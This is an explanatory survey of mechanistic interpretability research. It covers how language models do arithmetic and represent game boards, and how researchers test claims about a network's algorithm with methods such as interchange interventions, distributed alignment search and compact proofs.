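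This evidence is strong for the helix and much weaker for the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so they don't know whether the model multiplies coordinates, like the clock, or averages them, like the pizza algorithm. They also acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other models. On three other tasks, including division by 5, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose fit.

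### Parallel paths in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, they describe parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and another works out its last digit. The second path includes a lookup feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, so the model can get the exact answer without carrying a digit.

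When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph showed no such step, so a model's own description isn't good evidence of its algorithm.

### Do these accounts conflict?

| | Heuristics | Helix | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
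| Unit of explanation | types of neuron | curves, and the neurons that read them | features |
| Main test | removing neurons that match a prompt | replacing activations with a formula's values | tracing effects between features |
| Main result | matching neurons matter far more than others | about 75% of performance with fitted neuron inputs | separate paths for approximate size and last digit |

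The percentages in these studies measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues' 96% shows that they found the right components, not that heuristics explain what those components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% tests a description more directly, because they replaced the model's own values with values from the description. But their formula has up to 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or more than 120,000 across 4,587 neurons, while the task has only 10,000 possible questions.

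The two accounts are largely compatible at the level of single neurons. A neuron whose activity follows a wave of period 2 in the first number is most active for either even or odd numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the helix. On either account, removing the neuron would hurt performance most where it is most active, so the removal experiments can't distinguish between them.

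The lookup feature also fits both accounts. Features for last digits could take their input from the circle with period 10, while the path for approximate size could use the line and the circle with period 100. A procedure can also include a lookup table. Children who add column by column have memorized the sums of single digits, and their method is general because they use the same sums in every column.

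The disagreement is about how the middle layers combine the two numbers. They might apply one operation to all pairs, as Haiku's boundary heads do for all line widths, or they might apply many rules that each cover some pairs and together produce approximately the right helix. Nobody has isolated this step in these models, so the evidence doesn't support calling it either a clock or a bag of heuristics.

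All of these models date from 2021 to 2024. The neuron and helix studies used numbers that the models read as single tokens. Models that read each digit separately, such as Gemma-2-9B, need extra steps to combine the digits.

### A board model made of local rules

The same question came up in work on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves. Probes could still recover the state of the board from its activations.

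Linear probes work almost perfectly if researchers label each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. Converting between the two labeling schemes depends on whose turn it is, which normally depends on whether the move number is odd or even. No weighted sum can do this conversion, for the same reason that no weighted sum computes parity. When researchers edited the board represented in the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network seemed to keep a model of the game and apply the rules to it.

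In 2024, other researchers examined how the eight-layer network computes the board and found many local rules. One neuron roughly implements the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It applies only to those squares, not to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

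A second group of neurons recognizes arrangements that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three of the layers identified about 75% of them almost perfectly. Removing one such neuron from a middle layer typically lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the network has other ways to reach the same prediction. The researchers thought a collection of independent heuristics was the best explanation, but couldn't rule out that the network also runs a more compact algorithm.

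The network's structure makes it impractical to update the board move by move, as a person would. Its representation of the board is complete only around layer 5, so the finished board from the previous move comes too late for the earlier layers that have to compute the current one. Updating the board by one move per layer, like the running-bit network for parity, would take up to 60 layers for a full game, and the network has only eight.

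So the network can have a board model, in the sense that it represents the board, and still use local heuristics to compute that representation. A large set of rules can also form an algorithm. If a short program could generate all the rules for a board of any size, the network would be running one parallel procedure across many neurons, much like a circuit from a uniform family. The A4 neuron is evidence against this, since its rule doesn't carry over to other squares.

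The claim that a model runs a collection of heuristics can also be empty, because any calculation can be broken down into simple rules if the list can be any length. The claim is informative only if the rules are few enough to write down, or if they fail where a general procedure would succeed. Researchers are also more likely to find simple rules than complicated data structures, so the evidence probably overstates how much networks rely on heuristics.

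### Symbolic structure in GPT-OSS

A study from August 2026 tested newer models for something that a general procedure would need. To calculate 7 + −6 × 3, a model has to represent not only which numbers are present but also where each one belongs. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, call the elements fillers and their positions roles. They tested whether activations x have the form

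x = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a vector for a filler, each r is a vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result. In a simple case, A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1,0) and (0,1). Then CA becomes (3,0) + (0,1) = (3,1), whereas AC becomes (1,3). A plain sum of letter values would be 4 in both cases.

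Their method, DISCOVER, fits this equation to a network's activations. The researchers choose the roles, and training finds the vectors. They then replace the network's activations with the equation's values and check whether the network still gives the right answers. They found good fits for lists and sentences in seven language models. They studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b most closely, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. When they replaced the activations for the input at every layer, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

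Editing single parts of the equation also worked. In −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues replaced the 3 with an 8 inside the network, and the answer changed from −14 to −34. This type of edit succeeded 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, including those that moved a word or number to a different role, the average success rate was 90.3%.

These results are evidence that GPT-OSS doesn't handle such inputs as unstructured collections of words and numbers. They don't show that it runs a general procedure, because the equation describes the representations and not how the network produces or uses them. Heuristics could use structured representations too. The equation may also contain more structure than the network does, since a richer set of roles can always reproduce a simpler one.

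McCoy and colleagues' final test bears more directly on the question of heuristics. They fitted the equation without certain combinations, such as a particular word as the subject of a sentence, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If a network stored each combination separately, the fitted equation would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. When several combinations were missing, the equation did much better than separate storage would allow on the logic, code and grammar tasks, but not on arithmetic. GPT-OSS may represent numbers and their positions less systematically than words, although noise could also explain the arithmetic result.

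The symbolic structure is approximate even where it is clearly present. McCoy and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It got 71% of the sentences exactly right from middle-layer activations and 96% from the equation's values, which it had never seen in training. The researchers conclude that the model's activations contain a noisy version of the symbolic structure, and that the equation removes some of the noise.

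## How is a claim about a network's algorithm tested?

McCoy and colleagues tested their equation by putting its values into GPT-OSS. Researchers can test a proposed algorithm in a similar way, because an algorithm predicts how the output will change if one of its intermediate values changes.

### Swapping one variable between two runs

Causal abstraction holds between a network and a simpler algorithm if each variable in the algorithm has a matching part in the network, and changing that part always affects the network's output in the same way as changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. The usual test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm undergoes the same swap as the network:

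1. Write down the candidate algorithm, with its variables and the operation that produces each one.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network, such as a direction in the residual stream at a certain layer and position.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the base, but copy the matching part from its run on the source.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source.
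5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The share of pairs on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the school method of addition as an example. The base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The algorithm carries a 1 on the base but not on the source, so replacing the base's carry with the source's changes its answer from 42 to 32. If the network also outputs 32 when the matching part is copied from the source, this supports the match between the carry and that part. 32 isn't the right answer to either problem, and a network that copied the source's answer would output 77.

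### A stored count or a stored parity bit?

Suppose a network computes the parity of five-bit strings, and a researcher thinks that one layer stores the number of ones. Swapping the layer's activations between runs can't show whether it stores the count or only the parity bit. For example, replacing its activations on 10110, which has three ones, with those on 00100, which has one, should leave the answer at 1 whether the layer stores the count or the parity bit.

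Moving the activation in small steps can separate the two accounts. The researcher averages the layer's activations over all strings with one 1, does the same for strings with two, and takes the difference as a step. Adding this step repeatedly to the activation for 00100 gives different predictions:

| Steps added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
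| Predicted answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored parity bit | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Predicted answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network stores a count, the answer alternates at each step, whereas if it stores a bit, the answer switches once, assuming later layers only check whether the value is above some threshold.

Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network would pass this test for a count. Adding 1/6 to the share of ones at every position moves the mark to the next position, which flips the answer. Adding 1/12 instead leaves equal marks at two neighbouring positions, and the network then gives both answers the same probability.

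The test works only if the activations for successive counts lie along a straight line. If they lie on a curve, as they do for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeated steps in one direction soon leave the curve. Moving from one count's average activation to the next would follow the curve, but a network that stored only a parity bit would then alternate too, so the test couldn't distinguish it from one that stored the count. If the network stores only a bit, later steps also create activations that no real string produces, and the network could respond to those unpredictably.

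### Causal scrubbing and algorithmic signatures

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test whether an explanation leaves out something important. Researchers replace activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

The strings 10110 and 11100 are equivalent for a network that only counts ones, since both contain three. After one layer, however, the network that keeps a running bit stores a 1 at the second position for 10110 and a 0 for 11100. Copying that 0 into the run on 10110 changes the final answer from 1 to 0, so causal scrubbing would reject the claim that this network counts. Causal scrubbing would not help distinguish a stored count from a stored parity bit, because two strings with the same count always have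 the same parity.

The algorithmic signatures that Li and colleagues used for permutations are less demanding, because researchers can compare them without first finding exactly where the network holds each variable.

### Distributed alignment search

Finding that part is often difficult, because a variable can extend over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions hold the variable. With a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

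h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction v in a network's activations that represents a variable in the proposed algorithm. It runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base activation's value along v with the source's, leaving everything at right angles to v unchanged. Training adjusts v, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers then test v on new pairs of inputs. If a variable needs more than one direction, DAS learns several at right angles to each other.

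In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS on a well-studied task for GPT-2. In "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a bag to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A simple algorithm for this task determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. After GPT-2's ninth layer, a single direction in the residual stream reached an interchange accuracy of 70% for this position variable. No single attention head in that layer got above 0%, so a researcher who patched one head at a time would have missed the variable. The two most important heads together stayed below 20%.

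### Success through a dormant pathway

DAS looks for any direction that has the right effect, so it may find one the network doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain this with a three-neuron network that copies its input x to its output. The first and third neurons take the value x, and the second is always 0. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second.

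The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but never varies, so it is a dormant pathway. Patching along a direction that combines the two equally links the first neuron's variation to the second neuron's influence:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
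| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched network outputs 5, as if its input had been 5. But neuron 3, which normally carries the input to the output, still has its old value of 1. The patch produced the right result through a pathway the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction among the neurons of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased it. They expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between two communicating components. In GPT-2, these layers have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the layer's output. Some of these are likely to vary with whatever property a researcher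 is looking for.

The same mechanism could explain why earlier researchers were able to change facts in language models by editing weights in places where the facts did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so an edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

They don't reject subspace patching altogether. In GPT-2's residual stream, they found a direction for the position variable and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write to it and read from it. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

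### The reply

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion". Inputs naturally cause variation along directions that the next layer ignores, and in their view this is a fact about the geometry of representations that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

They also criticize the test that Makelov and colleagues used to detect misleading directions. The test splits a direction into a part that has no effect on the next layer and a part that does, then patches only along the second part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction fails. Neuron 3 is the obvious right answer in the tiny network, but it fails this test. Patching only the part that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change.

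By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the right one does. Wu and colleagues add that the critics' code rescales each part to length 1, which they say would make matters worse. In this example, though, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so both get the same result on the test. The tiny network is an extreme case because it has only one output, but it shows that the test can't replace knowing which pathway the network normally uses.

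Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find the variable. The 46.7% figure measures a change in relative scores, which can be misleading. A patch that lowered the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the model's preference without changing its answer.

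In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this could confirm only the algorithm "return the source's answer", which fits almost any model that answers correctly. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote that reply, later became an author of the conference version of the criticism, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

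### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that patching a direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than copying the entire activation vector, even though the vector contains that direction. When they swapped positive and negative film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction in the model's last activation vector moved its answer three times as far as replacing the whole review.

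If a vector is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part provably add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model assigns a higher probability to the desired answer, so it favours directions that have a larger effect than the whole vector.

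When training instead aimed to match the effect of the full input, the learned effect came close to that target across 14 models. Cross-entropy training also produced small effects at places in the network where copying everything had no significant effect. These effects arose largely because the patched activations changed where later heads attended.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole vector alongside any learned effect. This comparison would have raised doubts about the feed-forward direction in GPT-2. It would not have revealed the problem with the misleading direction in the tiny network, where copying all three neurons also gives 5, because a learned effect can be the right size and still come from the wrong pathway.

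### Networks with known algorithms

Researchers can check an interpretability method more directly on a network whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns programs in the language RASP into transformer weights. Shaw and colleagues' ALTA also includes an interpreter that lists every variable's value at every layer. When their running-bit program runs on the string 101, the value at the last position should start at 1, stay at 1 after the first layer, and change to 0 after the second. If researchers use a method to find this variable in the compiled network, they can check the result against these values.

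But compiled networks are unusually tidy. In ALTA, each possible value of a variable such as the running bit has its own dimension, attention is nearly all-or-nothing, and there is no layer normalization. A method could work perfectly on compiled networks and still fail on a trained network whose features overlap.

Another option is to train a network to follow a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues did this for the task with the two names, then measured how well different methods identified the circuit's connections. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best method, which estimates effects from gradients, scored 0.81. Patching each connection separately scored only 0.28, even though it measures each effect exactly. They had to use fewer examples for this slow method, which might explain part of the low score. Measuring connections one at a time can also miss what several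 of them do together.

### What the benchmark found

The main part of *MIB* for testing algorithms measures how well different methods can locate a given variable in ordinary language models. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. For questions about cities, the variables are a city's country, continent and language, and for addition, the variable is the carry.

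DAS learns new directions for each variable. The other methods start with existing units, such as neurons (here meaning individual entries of the activation vector) or sparse-autoencoder features, and learn which of them to swap. The simplest method swaps the whole vector. These are the interchange accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
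|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right choice | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the right choice | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall, which Mueller and colleagues consider unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since both were selected by the same method. The features usually did somewhat worse than the neurons. But the benchmark supplies the variables in advance, so it doesn't test how well autoencoders can be used to find new ones.

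Many of these tests require one variable to change while the others stay the same, but copying the whole vector changes them all. In the addition example, copying it would tend to produce 77 instead of 32. DAS's advantage over copying the whole vector is therefore not an example of the overshooting that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe.

No method found strong evidence of a carry. In Gemma-2 2B, the results were at chance, and DAS did slightly worse than the methods based on neurons or autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable. This would fit the earlier studies, in which models added numbers with heuristics, waves or parallel paths instead of the school method. Alternatively, the models could represent the carry in a way that linear directions can't capture.

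A public competition later in 2025 gave some evidence on the second possibility. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. For a city's country in Llama-3.1, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. For the carry, the team submitted only its simpler version, which scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible nonlinear methods can find variables that the model doesn't have, so higher scores need additional checks.

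The benchmark also leaves out every example the model gets wrong, so a proposed algorithm could score 100% without explaining any of the model's mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses a stricter standard that does cover mistakes. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss or accuracy. "Mechanistic" means that the estimate is deduced from the network's structure, not measured by running examples and counting how many the network gets right.

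Such an estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose between ten answers, someone who hasn't looked at its weights could estimate an accuracy of 10%. Hilton gives two ways to judge the quality of an estimate.

The first compares the mechanistic estimate with random sampling. For the same amount of computation, the estimate should on average come at least as close to the true accuracy as running the network on random inputs does. This is hard because sampling works well. If a network is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random inputs are enough to measure its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

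The second is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. If an explanation depends on a weight being positive when it could just as easily have been negative, that adds one bit to the total. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization training used to select the weights. If the total is higher, the explanation relies on coincidences that training doesn't account for.

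### Ten weights and 40 bits

The first worked example in ARC's *AlgZoo* is a recurrent network with two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers and reports the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller one. ARC also constructed a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. After reading x₀ and then x₁, its neurons hold

max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁).

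The algorithm subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign. For 3 followed by 5, the values are 2 and 0, so the first number is smaller.

This algorithm explains why the trained network usually gets the right answer, but not why it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. To explain the mistakes, ARC shows that the difference between the network's two output scores always has the form a·x₀ − b·x₁. The positive numbers a and b differ across six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the answer is right as long as a particular one of a and b is larger. In the other two, a and b need to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. The mismatch slightly tilts the line where the network switches its answer, giving an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000.

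| What the explanation checks | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether each of four is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That a and b nearly match in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible amount of optimization for this network, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. The estimate also takes only a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to measure such a rare error.

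### From 32 parameters to 432

*AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less understood when it released the collection in January 2026 has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every region separately would have taken too many steps, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but they were less certain that it amounted to full understanding.

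The next network the researchers studied in depth has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they looked for features instead.

They described five neurons fairly well. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. If the network has read 0.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, these neurons hold about 1.2 and 0.3. Two others store the maximum of all the numbers except a particular one, minus the latest number. These values are useful because when the excluded number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that gets 99% of sequences right.

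Even so, ARC doesn't claim to understand the trained network. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in their hand-built version. Their descriptions of the neurons are approximate, and the errors matter more for complicated neurons. They have good descriptions of some features and a plausible algorithm for the task, but neither gives an estimate of the 95.3%. ARC would consider matching the efficiency of sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and offered it as a challenge to other researchers.

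This standard is stricter than many uses of interpretability require. Someone who wants to know whether a network uses counting doesn't need to predict its error rate to several decimal places. But large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so ARC argues that researchers who hope to understand those models completely should first be able to understand networks of this size.

### Compact proofs

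Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a related standard in 2024, which uses an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The explanation is better if the proof takes less computation and guarantees an accuracy closer to the real one. Running a network on every possible input also gives a proof, but it requires no understanding and quickly becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows.

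Testing a parity network on every string of a thousand bits would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. If a researcher can prove from the network's weights that its answer depends only on the number of ones, it is enough to check one string for each count from 0 to 1,000, or 1,001 cases. Wu, Jaburi and their co-authors used compact proofs of this kind to guarantee the accuracy of permutation networks.

A proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation is only approximate, so many small errors can make the guarantee useless even if they cancel out in practice. ARC's estimates don't have to provide a guarantee, so ARC can assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel.

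## Can several explanations pass the same tests?

The same network can pass every test for two different algorithms. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained networks so small that they could check most of the possible explanations one by one.

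### Explaining the parity of two bits

The main task is XOR, the parity of a two-bit string. The answer is 1 for 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11. In the example below, the network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. One is to find a learned circuit and then interpret it. For this, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, counting activations above a chosen cut-off as 1 and those below it as 0.

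The other way is to choose an algorithm first and locate it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues listed formulas that compute XOR with AND, OR and NOT, and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, and accepted a match only if the network and the formula agreed on every swap. This is what they found in one network:

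| | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 59 |
| Valid interpretations of those circuits | 114,230 |
| Formulas for XOR that they tried | 56 |
| Formulas that matched the network perfectly | 4 |

One of the 59 circuits has 24 interpretations. A neuron in its first layer is most active for the input 00, less active for 01 and 10, and least active for 11. With a cut-off of 0.321, only its activation for 00 counts as 1, so the neuron computes "neither bit is 1". With a cut-off of −0.003, its activation for every input except 11 counts as 1, so it computes "the bits are not both 1". The other first-layer neuron follows the same pattern. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron computes "neither bit is 1" and the second computes "the bits are not both 1", and the reverse is true in the other half.

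Another explanation that fits is that the activation of both neurons falls as the number of ones rises. The search could not return this explanation because it allowed each neuron only two values.

The total of 114,230 overstates how much the explanations differ. Two of the 24 interpretations differ only in what the output gate would do if both of its inputs were 0, which never happens in this circuit. An intervention that forced both inputs to 0 might show which is right. Two of the four matching formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent. But the 59 circuits contain different neurons and connections, so they place the calculation in different parts of the network.

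Larger networks had many more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although they searched only the sparser circuits. The median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

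They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has made a similar count for a language model, so large models trained on varied data may have fewer rival explanations.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any map that has an exact inverse, however complex. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

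- There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, although the second and third can fail.

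The result is less surprising if we think of the map as a huge lookup table. Suppose a network computes parity by keeping a running bit, and someone claims that it counts ones. Since every string has its own activations, a complex enough map can identify the string 10110 from its activations and translate them into a count of 3 plus some other numbers. A swap then replaces the 3 with a 2 from another string, so the answer should change from 1 to 0. To translate back, the map only has to pick an activation vector for which the network outputs 0. The intervention therefore succeeds even though only the map computes the count.

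Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of several sizes on the task with the two names. Their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The fifth assumption is therefore not always necessary.

Restricting the map to rotations restored much of the test's value. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, rotations worked worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the relevant variables are easier to reach in the first. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

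But a rotation will miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way, such as along a curve. A more complex map can capture these variables, but it can also find algorithms that the network doesn't implement. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

Testing on new inputs helps distinguish between competing explanations. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences containing one set of names and tested it on sentences containing different names, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that it can be learned from examples or will work on new inputs.

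### Linear maps can also mislead

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that even linear maps can make a network appear to run an algorithm it doesn't use. With a rotation, a swap of one variable reads and writes along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction, v, and write along another, u:

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) u

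The only condition is v · u = 1. For example, with two-number activations, let v = (1, 0.1) and u = (0, 10). If the source exceeds the base by 1 in the first number and equals it in the second, the swap leaves the first number unchanged and adds 10 to the second, so it connects the two numbers even if the network never does.

Sutter and colleagues used this to re-examine whether Llama-3.1 8B has a variable for the carry in two-digit addition, after an earlier benchmark had found little evidence of one. They made DAS slightly more flexible by allowing any linear map within two dimensions. Interchange accuracy was then high, as it would be if the model had a carry variable.

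They then removed those two dimensions from the model's activations. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model does not seem to rely on them, although other parts of the network could have compensated. The map had combined two perpendicular directions, one that distinguished problems that need a carry from those that don't and one that changed the answer by 10.

The same method made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B continued with a singular or a plural verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are", a rule no competent model of English would use. When the researchers looked for a variable the model plausibly does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction that distinguished the inputs could also steer the verb. It is therefore useful to add a check to an interchange test for whether the direction that distinguishes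 the inputs aligns with the one that steers the output, though a network could in principle use different directions for the same variable.

### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing one explanation by asking whether two models share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

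Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample by changing components of each model that don't matter for the task, which should preserve the model's interpretation. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If two models share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. The score is near 1 if the models are indistinguishable by this test, and near 0 if each is always closer to its own variants.

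Sun and Toneva first tested the score on transformers with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and made 100 transformers from each. Pairs of transformers made from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs from a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

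On the task with the two names, models resembled others in their own family, with scores averaging 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. If the method is reliable, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply their interpretation to the one with 2.8 billion.

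Sun and Toneva's last case study compares tasks instead of models. GPT-2's next-word prediction is too complex to interpret as a whole, so they compared it with a simpler task, naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 across all words and symbols. It was clearly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence, and for closing brackets and quotation marks, where grammar matters most.

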